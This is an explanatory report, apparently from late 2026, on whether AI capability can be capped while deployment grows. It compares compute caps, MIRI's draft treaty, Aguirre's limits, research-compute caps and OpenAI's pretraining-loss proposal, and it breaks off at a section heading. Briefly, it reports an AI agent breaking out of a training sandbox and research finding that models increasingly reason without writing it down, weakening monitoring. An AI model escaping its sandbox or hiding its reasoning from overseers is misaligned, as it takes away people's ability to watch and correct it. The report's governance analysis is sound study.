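# Can AI Capability Be Held at a Ceiling While Deployment Grows?

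## What a capability ceiling is and how it could be set

A capability ceiling is a level of ability that an AI system should not exceed, however people use it. Most of those who proposed one in 2026 would let businesses, scientists and the public use AI more and more while limiting how capable the systems become. Whether use can grow without raising capability is partly a technical question, because what a system can do depends to some degree on how people run it.

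The idea of a capability ceiling drew wide attention in October 2026 at the Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley, California, for AI executives, researchers, officials and campaigners. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported that several speakers there thought it might be necessary to limit how intelligent future systems may become. They gave few details and spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners repeat what was said but not identify the speaker. The suggestion came from a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems research and train their own successors at a growing speed. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, found that "pacing the frontier", or deliberately controlling when developers build more capable AI, had become a much more mainstream position within a year. More than 1,300 employees and leaders of the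 top AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing.

Two of the leading developers soon followed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not specify where the first limit should lie or who would check it. Four days after OpenAI's piece, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its own view of how to measure progress in order to pace it.

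### Where a system's abilities come from

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well across an enormous body of writing and code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki treats this stage as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of "harnessing" it. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP each, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). That figure is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, above 10^25.

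Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of that text, given what came before. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it a quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. The loss depends on the text as well as the model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed sample of its own code.

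Post-training is all the training that the developer does after pretraining. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants, and that it does not affect pretraining loss. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes largely to reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose. The developer or someone else may do it, and nobody needs the developer's consent to fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone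 can download, run and retrain.

A trained model needs computation every time it runs, which is called inference compute. A model that uses more of it, by writing out longer reasoning or making several attempts, often gives better answers with the same parameters. Programmers also surround the model with a scaffold, software that supplies tools, memory, instructions and repeated steps, so that the model can search files or run a program and react to the result. Because a trained model is a file, its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term non-model gains for increases in capability that do not come from a better base model. To compare any such technique with plain pretraining, researchers estimate its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by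 which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. A prompting method that helps as much as ten times the training compute has a compute-equivalent gain of ten.

### One answer, one system, all the copies

A ceiling could limit what a model does in response to one request, what a system built around the model does, or what all the running copies achieve together. A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ.

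Suppose a company's booking program has a fault that sometimes charges customers twice. An engineer gives a model the relevant file and asks once for a repair. The model succeeds at repairs of this kind one time in five. The engineer then puts the same model in a scaffold that lets it search the whole program, write a repair, run the company's tests and try again if they fail, for up to ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and the tests recognise a correct repair, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The company has 500 faults of similar difficulty. If it starts 500 copies of the system, one for each fault, it can expect to fix about 446 by evening, even though the model's success rate on a single request is still one in five.

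A ceiling on the single answer would have prevented none of this. A rule limiting the system would have to cover the scaffold and the number of attempts. Limiting the joint result of many copies would require someone to count them, and in practice they may belong to thousands of customers who know nothing of one another.

The example is favourable to the scaffold. If a model lacks the idea that a problem needs, ten attempts may all fail in the same way, and much work has no test that can tell a good result from a bad one. The 500 repairs also involve more work of the same difficulty, and whether many copies can do something that no single copy can is a separate question. For some kinds of harm, though, quantity is enough. An intruder who uses the same 500 systems to look for a way into the booking program needs only one of them to succeed.

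Goemans and colleagues write that a "collective capability" can emerge from wide deployment and that nobody can predict it by examining the model. Their examples are mostly of things going wrong, such as one dominant model repeating the same subtle flaw everywhere, or agents in financial markets setting off a cascade of failures. These examples are better evidence that the whole behaves differently from its parts than that it is more capable. Some speakers at the Curve had in mind abilities that would mostly not show in the reply to a single question. Pariser reports that Helen Toner, who runs the research centre CSET, defined "minimum viable superintelligence" as AI that handles text, images and other media, works on its own for long periods, and learns continuously. She added that it could delegate work to many copies of itself.

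### Where a limit could apply

Rules could act at several points between the start of training and the use of the finished system:

- A limit on training compute forbids any training run larger than a stated number of FLOP.
- A limit on pretraining loss forbids developers to train a model that predicts an agreed sample of text better than a stated value.
- A limit on test scores applies to the trained model and takes effect when its results on agreed tests pass a stated mark.
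- A limit on tools leaves the model as it is and withholds such things as internet access, long-term memory or the ability to run programs.
- A limit on release lets a developer build a model above the line but not offer it to customers, and Newton considers this kind arguably in operation already.
- A limit on use in AI research keeps the strongest models out of the work of designing and training their successors.

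Newton also mentions caps on the compute available to a system and on the number of copies it may run. Of all these limits, only a cap on copies, or on the compute that runs them, would directly affect the joint result in the booking example. Limits on training compute, loss and scores act on the model, which the company in that example never changed. A limit on release keeps the most capable model inside the company that made it, where recursive self-improvement would begin, so preventing self-improvement there would also require a rule about research.

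### What it takes for a ceiling to hold reliably

A capability ceiling is reliable if the model stays at or below it in every permitted use, including uses that rely on methods invented after the model was tested. A use u includes the prompts, the tools, any further training, the inference compute and the number of copies. Let c(M, u) be the capability that model M achieves in use u. The ceiling L is reliable if c(M, u) ≤ L for every permitted u.

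Testers can try only some of the ways a model might be used. Elicitation is the work of getting the most out of a model through prompting, tools or training, and the best result testers reach is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what someone later gets the model to do. Suppose the ceiling is 145 on some scale. If careful testers reach 140 and a customer with a cleverer scaffold reaches 148 the next spring, the gap is 8 and the ceiling has failed, even though the testers were honest and the model has not changed.

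Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at the developer Google DeepMind, consider a model's maximum capability an "increasingly elusive target" because long inference and experiments with scaffolds cost so much. (They call this maximum the model's capability ceiling, but in this report a ceiling is a limit that people impose.) They propose that developers ask instead what an actor with given resources could elicit within a given time. Testers can hope to answer that question, but a ceiling based on the answer would guarantee less, because it would cover only actors up to the assumed budget and only for the assumed period. Goemans and colleagues concede that even then, a developer may not foresee everything that others will elicit from a model.

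Someone who wants the stronger promise can permit fewer uses or leave a wide safety margin below the line. Restricting uses works only if the developer keeps the model on computers it controls, because anyone with the hardware can put an open-weight model to any use, regardless of the rules. Setting a safety margin requires estimating how large the elicitation gap will grow, which means predicting what other people will invent.

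### The lack of a unit

So far L has stood for a number, but ability has no natural unit. A model that answers 60% of a test's questions correctly is not 1.5 times as able as one that answers 40%, because the scores depend on which questions were chosen. A benchmark, or standard test, also distinguishes between models only in the middle of its range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that models of different ability can look the same if they all score 0% or all score 100%. Models tend to reach the top of a benchmark's range within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A ceiling set as a score on one benchmark would therefore soon be of little use. Pretraining loss has a definite unit, but it measures prediction, and models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in ability, as GPT-4o and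 o3 do.

The most developed attempt at a common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI estimates from 41 benchmarks. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty, D, and another for its slope, α, which reflects how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is an S-shaped function of the difference between capability and difficulty:

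score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, a model two units above it 88%, and a model one unit below it 27%. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit the results. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI scales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, and it warns that a value is meaningful only in comparison with others. GPT-5 mini, for example, is at about 142, and it scored 78% on a set of school competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test. GPT-5 nano, three points lower on the index, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

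Epoch AI regards the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that the S-curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Other curves could fit the same results and would space the models differently, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the distances between them. The choice of benchmarks matters too. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. Reasoning models appeared at about that time, but researchers were also releasing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, so the new tests may account for some of the acceleration.

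Uncertainty about the distances between scores matters less for a ceiling than for a forecast, since a regulator needs to know only whether a model is above or below the limit. Other features of the index would cause more trouble. A highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, so a system built for breaking into computers might fall below a general limit. (Epoch AI publishes a separate index for that field.) New results can slightly change the scores of models whose own data have not changed, so a model close to a legal limit could cross it without being modified. OpenAI wants a limit relative to people, but both fixed points on the scale are AI models, and the ECI has no conversion from its points to human ability.

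An ECI value also describes a model under particular test conditions. The 142 is for GPT-5 mini at its medium reasoning setting, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that estimates can vary with how evaluators run a model. The index has no entry for the booking company's scaffold or its 500 copies.

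## The case for limiting the computation used in training

Training compute has the definite unit that ability lacks. A FLOP is the same for every model, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips. Each can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, and a well-run training program achieves perhaps half of that. Together, the sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A regulator who knows which chips a company has can therefore work out what the company cannot train, which testing cannot reveal because it requires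 a finished model.

The chips are also hard to get. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and difficult to produce. Software crosses borders easily, but only ASML makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips. That gives a government something physical to control, although finding hidden chips is a separate problem.

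The case for a compute limit depends on compute having a large effect on ability. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call total training compute a key determinant of what large models can do, and Scher and colleagues attribute recent advances "first and foremost" to growth in it. A compute limit also takes effect before a dangerous model exists. Aguirre thinks this matters a great deal, because a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it.

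The main objection is that compute is only a proxy for capability and risk. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, distinguishes the gap between compute and capability from the gap between capability and risk. A developer with better data or algorithms gets a better model from the same amount of compute, and the harm a model does depends on who uses it and for what. Most people who propose compute limits accept this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. The proposals differ mainly in how they try to make up for the proxy's weakness.

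### The agreement drafted at MIRI

Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries could join. It forbids the development of superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Since nobody knows when further progress would produce such a system, the working rules count FLOP:

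- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must declare the run in advance and show inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can halt the run.
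- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty prohibits training.
- The treaty also prohibits any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. All further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training.

The technical body could make exceptions, even above 10^24 operations, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A developer would gain nothing by switching to less precise arithmetic, because the rules use the higher of two totals, the raw number of operations and the number converted to a standard precision.

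Before the MIRI draft, *Taking control* (2023) proposed a similar scheme, with a "danger threshold" above which an international body would regulate training and a higher "moratorium threshold" above which it would forbid training. The thresholds in the MIRI draft are notably low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would have been illegal under that draft. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and about 30 had passed 10^25, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

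Leading models have since moved further above MIRI's line of 10^24 FLOP. McCandlish's figure of under 10^26 FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models would put them up to a hundred times above it. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported in December 2026 that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates the leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP. He was objecting to a proposed safety cutoff at 10^25, ten times MIRI's line, which he thought would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones.

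Scher and colleagues set the limit this low for two main reasons. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they regard a limit that is too high as far worse than one that is too low. They also expect better algorithms and data to increase the capability developers can get from each FLOP, both before the treaty takes effect and afterwards. At the threefold yearly improvement they cite, new models trained with 10^24 FLOP would match today's 10^26 FLOP models in a little over four years, so a lower limit would delay the point at which models reach a given capability.

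Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent because, like the MIRI draft, it set limits below what its signatories already had. The comparison fails in one respect, since the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, while the draft leaves existing models in service. Many of those models have open weights, and Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from using them. They think it is feasible to stop large modifications, so the draft sets a separate limit on post-training. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to build could be trained further with at most 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the original amount, in any one run.

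The capability ceiling under this treaty would therefore be well above what a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can do today. It would start at the level of the best model that existed when the treaty took effect, plus whatever permitted post-training, longer reasoning and better scaffolds could add, so every year of delay raises it.

Deployment could grow a good deal under the draft, which sets no limit on the number of users or copies. Companies could serve existing models to more customers, train new ones below the training limit and buy more chips, although the treaty's council could limit yearly chip production. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and the owner would have to switch them off if inspectors could not verify their use. The draft allows this growth because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough for running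 them to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. Their judgement about current models is now more than a year old, and the main worry in the discussion at the Curve was that models were approaching the point where they could automate much of AI research.

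Compute is only a proxy for capability, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability itself. They settle for compute because no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. To keep the compute limits in line with capability, the treaty would let its technical body test models trained between the two thresholds and lower the thresholds if those models were more capable than expected. It would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

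The research ban is probably necessary, since developers could otherwise train more capable models every year with the same number of FLOP. But it is harder to apply than a compute limit, because an inspector can count operations, while deciding whether a new way of selecting data would "significantly increase model capabilities" requires judgement. The draft is also unclear about whether the ban covers software like the booking company's scaffold. Its article on research mentions training methods and chips, and only the commentary extends the ban to algorithms used in inference.

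*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a milder measure, a temporary slowdown, and names MIRI's proposed treaty as one of two longer-lasting regimes that could follow it.

### Aguirre's limits on training and running

Anthony Aguirre would cap training compute at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit and more than any developer had used when he published the proposal in March 2025. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. He would also bar any system from running faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, whereas the MIRI draft has no speed cap. By his rough conversion, that is about 100,000 H100s running one system, which would reach 10^27 FLOP in just under four months. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

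His way of counting computation is unusually broad. The total for an output includes every computation that could have changed it, whether in inference, training or data preparation. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, the total also includes the large model's training. It excludes any computation done before a person made a significant change to the material, as well as trial models that people looked at and discarded.

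Under this method, if the booking company's 500 systems work separately, each answer has its own computation total and the speed limit applies to each system alone. If the systems read and build on one another's results, their computation counts toward the same output and the limit applies to all of them together. Aguirre's cap could therefore restrain a large team of cooperating copies, provided someone could trace which computation contributed to which answer. It would not limit the combined computation of thousands of customers running unconnected copies.

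The proposal also restricts deployment. Governments would forbid anyone to train or run a model above either cap until an international agreement lifted it. Below the caps, use could grow, but safety requirements would increase with a system's ability, breadth of application and independence. A developer whose system was strong in all three respects would need government approval of its safety plan before training, and would have to demonstrate that the risk was acceptably low before release. It would also be strictly liable for harm, meaning liable without proof of fault.

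Aguirre's extra requirements are meant to answer the objection that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He accepts that this makes a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool". He expects his caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but says that unless a cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent general AI powerful enough to disrupt society. Liability and safety rules would have to address that risk. He concedes that improving algorithms may force the cap down or make compute largely irrelevant, in which case governments would need limits based on capability or risk.

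A fixed cap can also go out of date quickly. If Sacks is right about the leading models, they have used up the room for growth that Aguirre's cap left in early 2025, and the cap would now freeze training computation near the frontier. By McCandlish's figure, most Claude models are still at least a factor of ten below the cap. Sacks and McCandlish may be describing different models, but a government adopting the cap today would need to know which figure applied to which developers.

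### Limiting research compute

The final training run uses only about 10% of the compute that goes into research and development, by one estimate based mainly on a single developer in a single year. Most of the rest goes into experiments, which developers use to find the better algorithms that weaken a training limit. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a 2026 proposal by the blogger felipecalerof, would therefore limit the whole research budget.

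The proposal would cap the compute each company may use for research and development in a year. Use just below the cap would be taxed at a rate that rises as the company nears the limit, with an exemption for small developers. A separate cap on any single training run would prevent a company from giving up its experiments for a year and using its whole allowance to train one model with about ten times the usual compute. The post gives no figures for the caps, which are meant to change as evidence comes in. A company could earn a larger research allowance by getting approval for its case that it can manage faster progress safely.

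The proposal limits research compute to address the proxy objection. Research compute is no better than training compute as a measure of what a particular model can do, but limiting it slows the discoveries that would increase the capability gained from each FLOP. This limit slows the growth of capability, and only the backstop resembles a ceiling. Capability may keep rising for as long as research continues, and felipecalerof wants it to, because a complete halt would let better chips and algorithms accumulate unused. Capability would then jump when the halt ended. As the unused improvements accumulated, a company or country could also gain more by breaking the rules, and could break them more cheaply.

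The research cap doesn't cover the use of finished models, which could grow freely. The post suggests taxing deployment only if AI causes mass unemployment, with higher rates for more capable systems if those are the ones replacing workers. Customers could avoid the tax by switching to open-weight models.

The cap's weak point is that research is hard to distinguish from other uses of compute. A single training run of 10^26 FLOP is difficult to disguise, but ten thousand small experiments can pass as customer traffic. Felipecalerof proposes to check a company's figures by subtracting the compute it uses to serve models from the total it owns, but admits that a dishonest company could label research as inference. Such a company could also split itself into several firms. Because the cap applies to each company separately, it would also hold back the leaders while their competitors caught up.

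### Large runs with dangerous aims

A note from Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a considerably narrower limit. If there were an international AI project, it alone would be allowed to do training runs that exceed some FLOP threshold and aim at AI that could meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or produce something as dangerous as engineered pathogens. Private companies could still train very large models for other purposes, and runs below the threshold would be unrestricted whatever their aim. The note proposes no limit on deployment and gives no number for the threshold.

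Governments could apply the rule in two ways. They could require a permit for every large run and grant it to trusted developers who accept oversight and agree not to improve the automation of AI research. Or they could let companies train without a permit and make it a crime to produce a large model with the forbidden abilities, which Forethought considers less restrictive but riskier. Either way, regulators would use compute to identify the few companies worth watching closely, then place supervisors on their premises and audit them at intervals during training. The note compares the rule to fraud law, which works even though no statute can list every way of committing fraud.

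This meets the proxy objection more directly than the other proposals, because a large but harmless model would be legal. But it depends on someone recognising the forbidden abilities, and the difficulty of doing that led Scher and colleagues to fall back on limiting compute. The line would be hard to draw in ordinary commercial work, because a model that writes and repairs software well has much of what machine-learning engineering requires, whatever its developer intended. Forethought also acknowledges that third parties might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. If they could do so with a small training run, it would fall below the FLOP threshold.

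## The case for limiting how capable a model measures

A compute limit constrains models less as developers learn to get more capability from each FLOP. A limit on a measurement of the model itself avoids that problem because it stays the same however much compute the training used. Pachocki proposed such a limit on 22 November 2026, with pretraining loss as the main measurement, and Altman and Brockman took it up in OpenAI's statement eight days later.

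Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and to commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Altman and Brockman say that the limits on superintelligence can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each threshold. Constantin reports that they call loss OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", and they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

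A model's pretraining loss is directly connected to how well developers can monitor it. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. The Chinese article *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (虎嗅网, 2026) describes OpenAI research from November 2026 finding that as pretraining loss falls, models get better at complex reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI had already seen some decline in how well people could monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra. If the relationship between loss and unwritten reasoning continues, each further drop in loss will leave developers with less reasoning to read.

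Neither OpenAI text names a numerical limit, a timetable, a penalty or a body to check compliance. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called OpenAI's principles "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point as the texts stand, because a limit that can rise and has no starting value does not yet forbid anything. Altman and Brockman answer that the rules have to be shared, or the cautious companies will fall behind. Their example, as Constantin reports it, is that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox, and lost ground to competitors as a result.

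### How the loss works

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If the text has N tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", then "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative logarithms are 3.00, 0.92 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 2.07. A better model that gave "chocolate" 0.2 and the other words the same probabilities would have a loss of 1.84. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two models have perplexities of 7.9 and 6.3. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it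 were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Pachocki justifies the measure by arguing that a good predictor is also a good compressor. A model with a loss of 0.69 could store the test text in about one bit per token, and one with a loss of 0.99 would need 1.43 bits. To predict the next line of a program well, a model has to use the program's regularities, including what its parts do. Pachocki thinks progress on the single task of prediction underlies most advances in AI.

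The table gives his figures, as listed in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and by 虎嗅网, and the perplexity calculated from each.

| Loss on OpenAI's test text | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
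| about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

These differences are small for such large effects. Between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open problems, the geometric average probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in the company's Slack threads.

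Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche could come in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He expects new abilities in the window from 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and today's tests may not cover them. These unknowns are a reason to have a limit, but they also make it hard to decide where to set one, because researchers have so far been able to link a loss to an ability only after the fact. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on this scale. Pachocki himself lists the gap between loss and practical evaluations among the proposal's problems.

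He also objects that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. Some of any text, such as an arbitrary variable name, is unpredictable even in principle, so the loss can never fall to zero. A model that goes from 0.76 to 0.68 on OpenAI's test text removes half of the error it could still remove if the floor is 0.60, but only a seventh if the floor is 0.20. A regulator that set a limit at 0.70 would not know how much of the removable error it was allowing models to remove.

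Even so, the measure has practical advantages over the alternatives. It reflects improvements in data and algorithms, which a count of FLOP misses. For this reason, a METR employee posting as Tenobrus thought loss was much better than compute alone, despite not being sure it was the right metric for pacing. Lorica notes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers also track loss throughout a training run, so they can see when a model is approaching the limit and stop. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can be used, for example, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

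### How fast the loss is falling

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures two days after Pachocki published them. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham plotted the 13 models' loss against their release dates and fitted two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026, where the second line starts, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

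The break greatly affects how soon a loss limit would restrict models. Starting from 0.76, loss would reach a limit of 0.70 in nearly three years at the older rate, but in less than five months at the newer one.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) objected that mostly public information is enough to explain the break. Gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it had a model code-named Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time to fix its pretraining, apply the accumulated research and then use the computing power it had been unable to exploit. Gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat"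 and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

The earlier figures fit this account fairly well. GPT-4 came out a few months after GPT-3.5, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them, then hardly moved. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure almost three years later, though the larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. METR's slow line therefore averages a steep drop and a long stall. The loss fell from 0.99 in late 2022 to 0.76 in late 2026, a little under 0.06 a year. The recent rate is about two and a half times that average, rather than seven times an earlier norm.

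If OpenAI was catching up, the fast decline should end once it has used its backlog, but if AI is now speeding up the research, the decline could continue. There is also some evidence that AI is speeding it up. Researchers who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining described a key insight that came out of discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an algorithm that worked only after Codex suggested a change. Both explanations may be partly right, and 13 data points are too few to separate them.

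The philosopher Toby Ord has a more basic worry, that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports this worry and doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out text. It also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Such a change can alter the loss by itself. Suppose the negative logarithms for a file add up to 200. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens, the loss is 200/250, or 0.80. If a new tokenizer cuts it into 230 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the loss rises to 0.87, although the model predicts the file exactly as well as before.

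The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer tokens, so failing to correct for the switch would make GPT-4o and its successors look worse than they were. Part of the long stall could then be an artifact of the switch. The switch would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed something again.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. OpenAI's scores on the index accelerated earlier, while its loss was nearly flat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that these scores began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025.

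On 5 December 2026, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and a colleague suggested an explanation for the missing break in benchmark scores. The Swedish article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) summarises it. Loss depends on how well a model predicts each token directly, whereas a benchmark score also depends on how much the model gains from additional output tokens, which varies between models. If the newer models predict much better but gain less from additional tokens than earlier reasoning models did, their benchmark scores could keep to the old trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

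### Why scores from different developers are not comparable

Kaplan's reply for Anthropic on 4 December included the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. The two curves don't show which company has the better predictor, because each company measures loss on its own code. As the Japanese summary *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains, a reader can therefore compare the slopes but not the values.

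Even slopes are hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the test text. If half of one company's test text is boilerplate that every recent model predicts almost perfectly, an improvement that lowers the loss on the other half by 0.10 lowers the average by only 0.05. A company with no boilerplate in its test would report twice the progress for the same improvement. This affects ratios such as METR's 7.1 less, because the text is the same before and after the break.

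A shared test dataset would remove the most obvious difference, and developers could correct for their different tokenizers by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a reasonable third party could assemble such a dataset fairly easily. They work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

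Differences in training data would still make models hard to compare. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of yearly datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on ten benchmarks instead of by their loss on a fixed text. A model trained on a lot of code, for example, will have a low loss on code whatever else it can do. They found that better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 over those years, and better model design by a factor of 3.7, so data, which most distorts the comparison by loss, was also the larger source of progress.

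Companies could meet a limit on code prediction by training on less code and more biology. A test text drawn from many fields would make this harder, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each field. The text would also have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would get too low a loss, and a leak might therefore put an honest company over the limit.

The same difficulty affects OpenAI's own curve to some extent. Raschka mentions the proportion of code in the training mix among the things developers adjust. If OpenAI raised that proportion in 2026, the loss on a test made of OpenAI's code could have fallen faster than the model improved at other things.

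### What a loss limit misses

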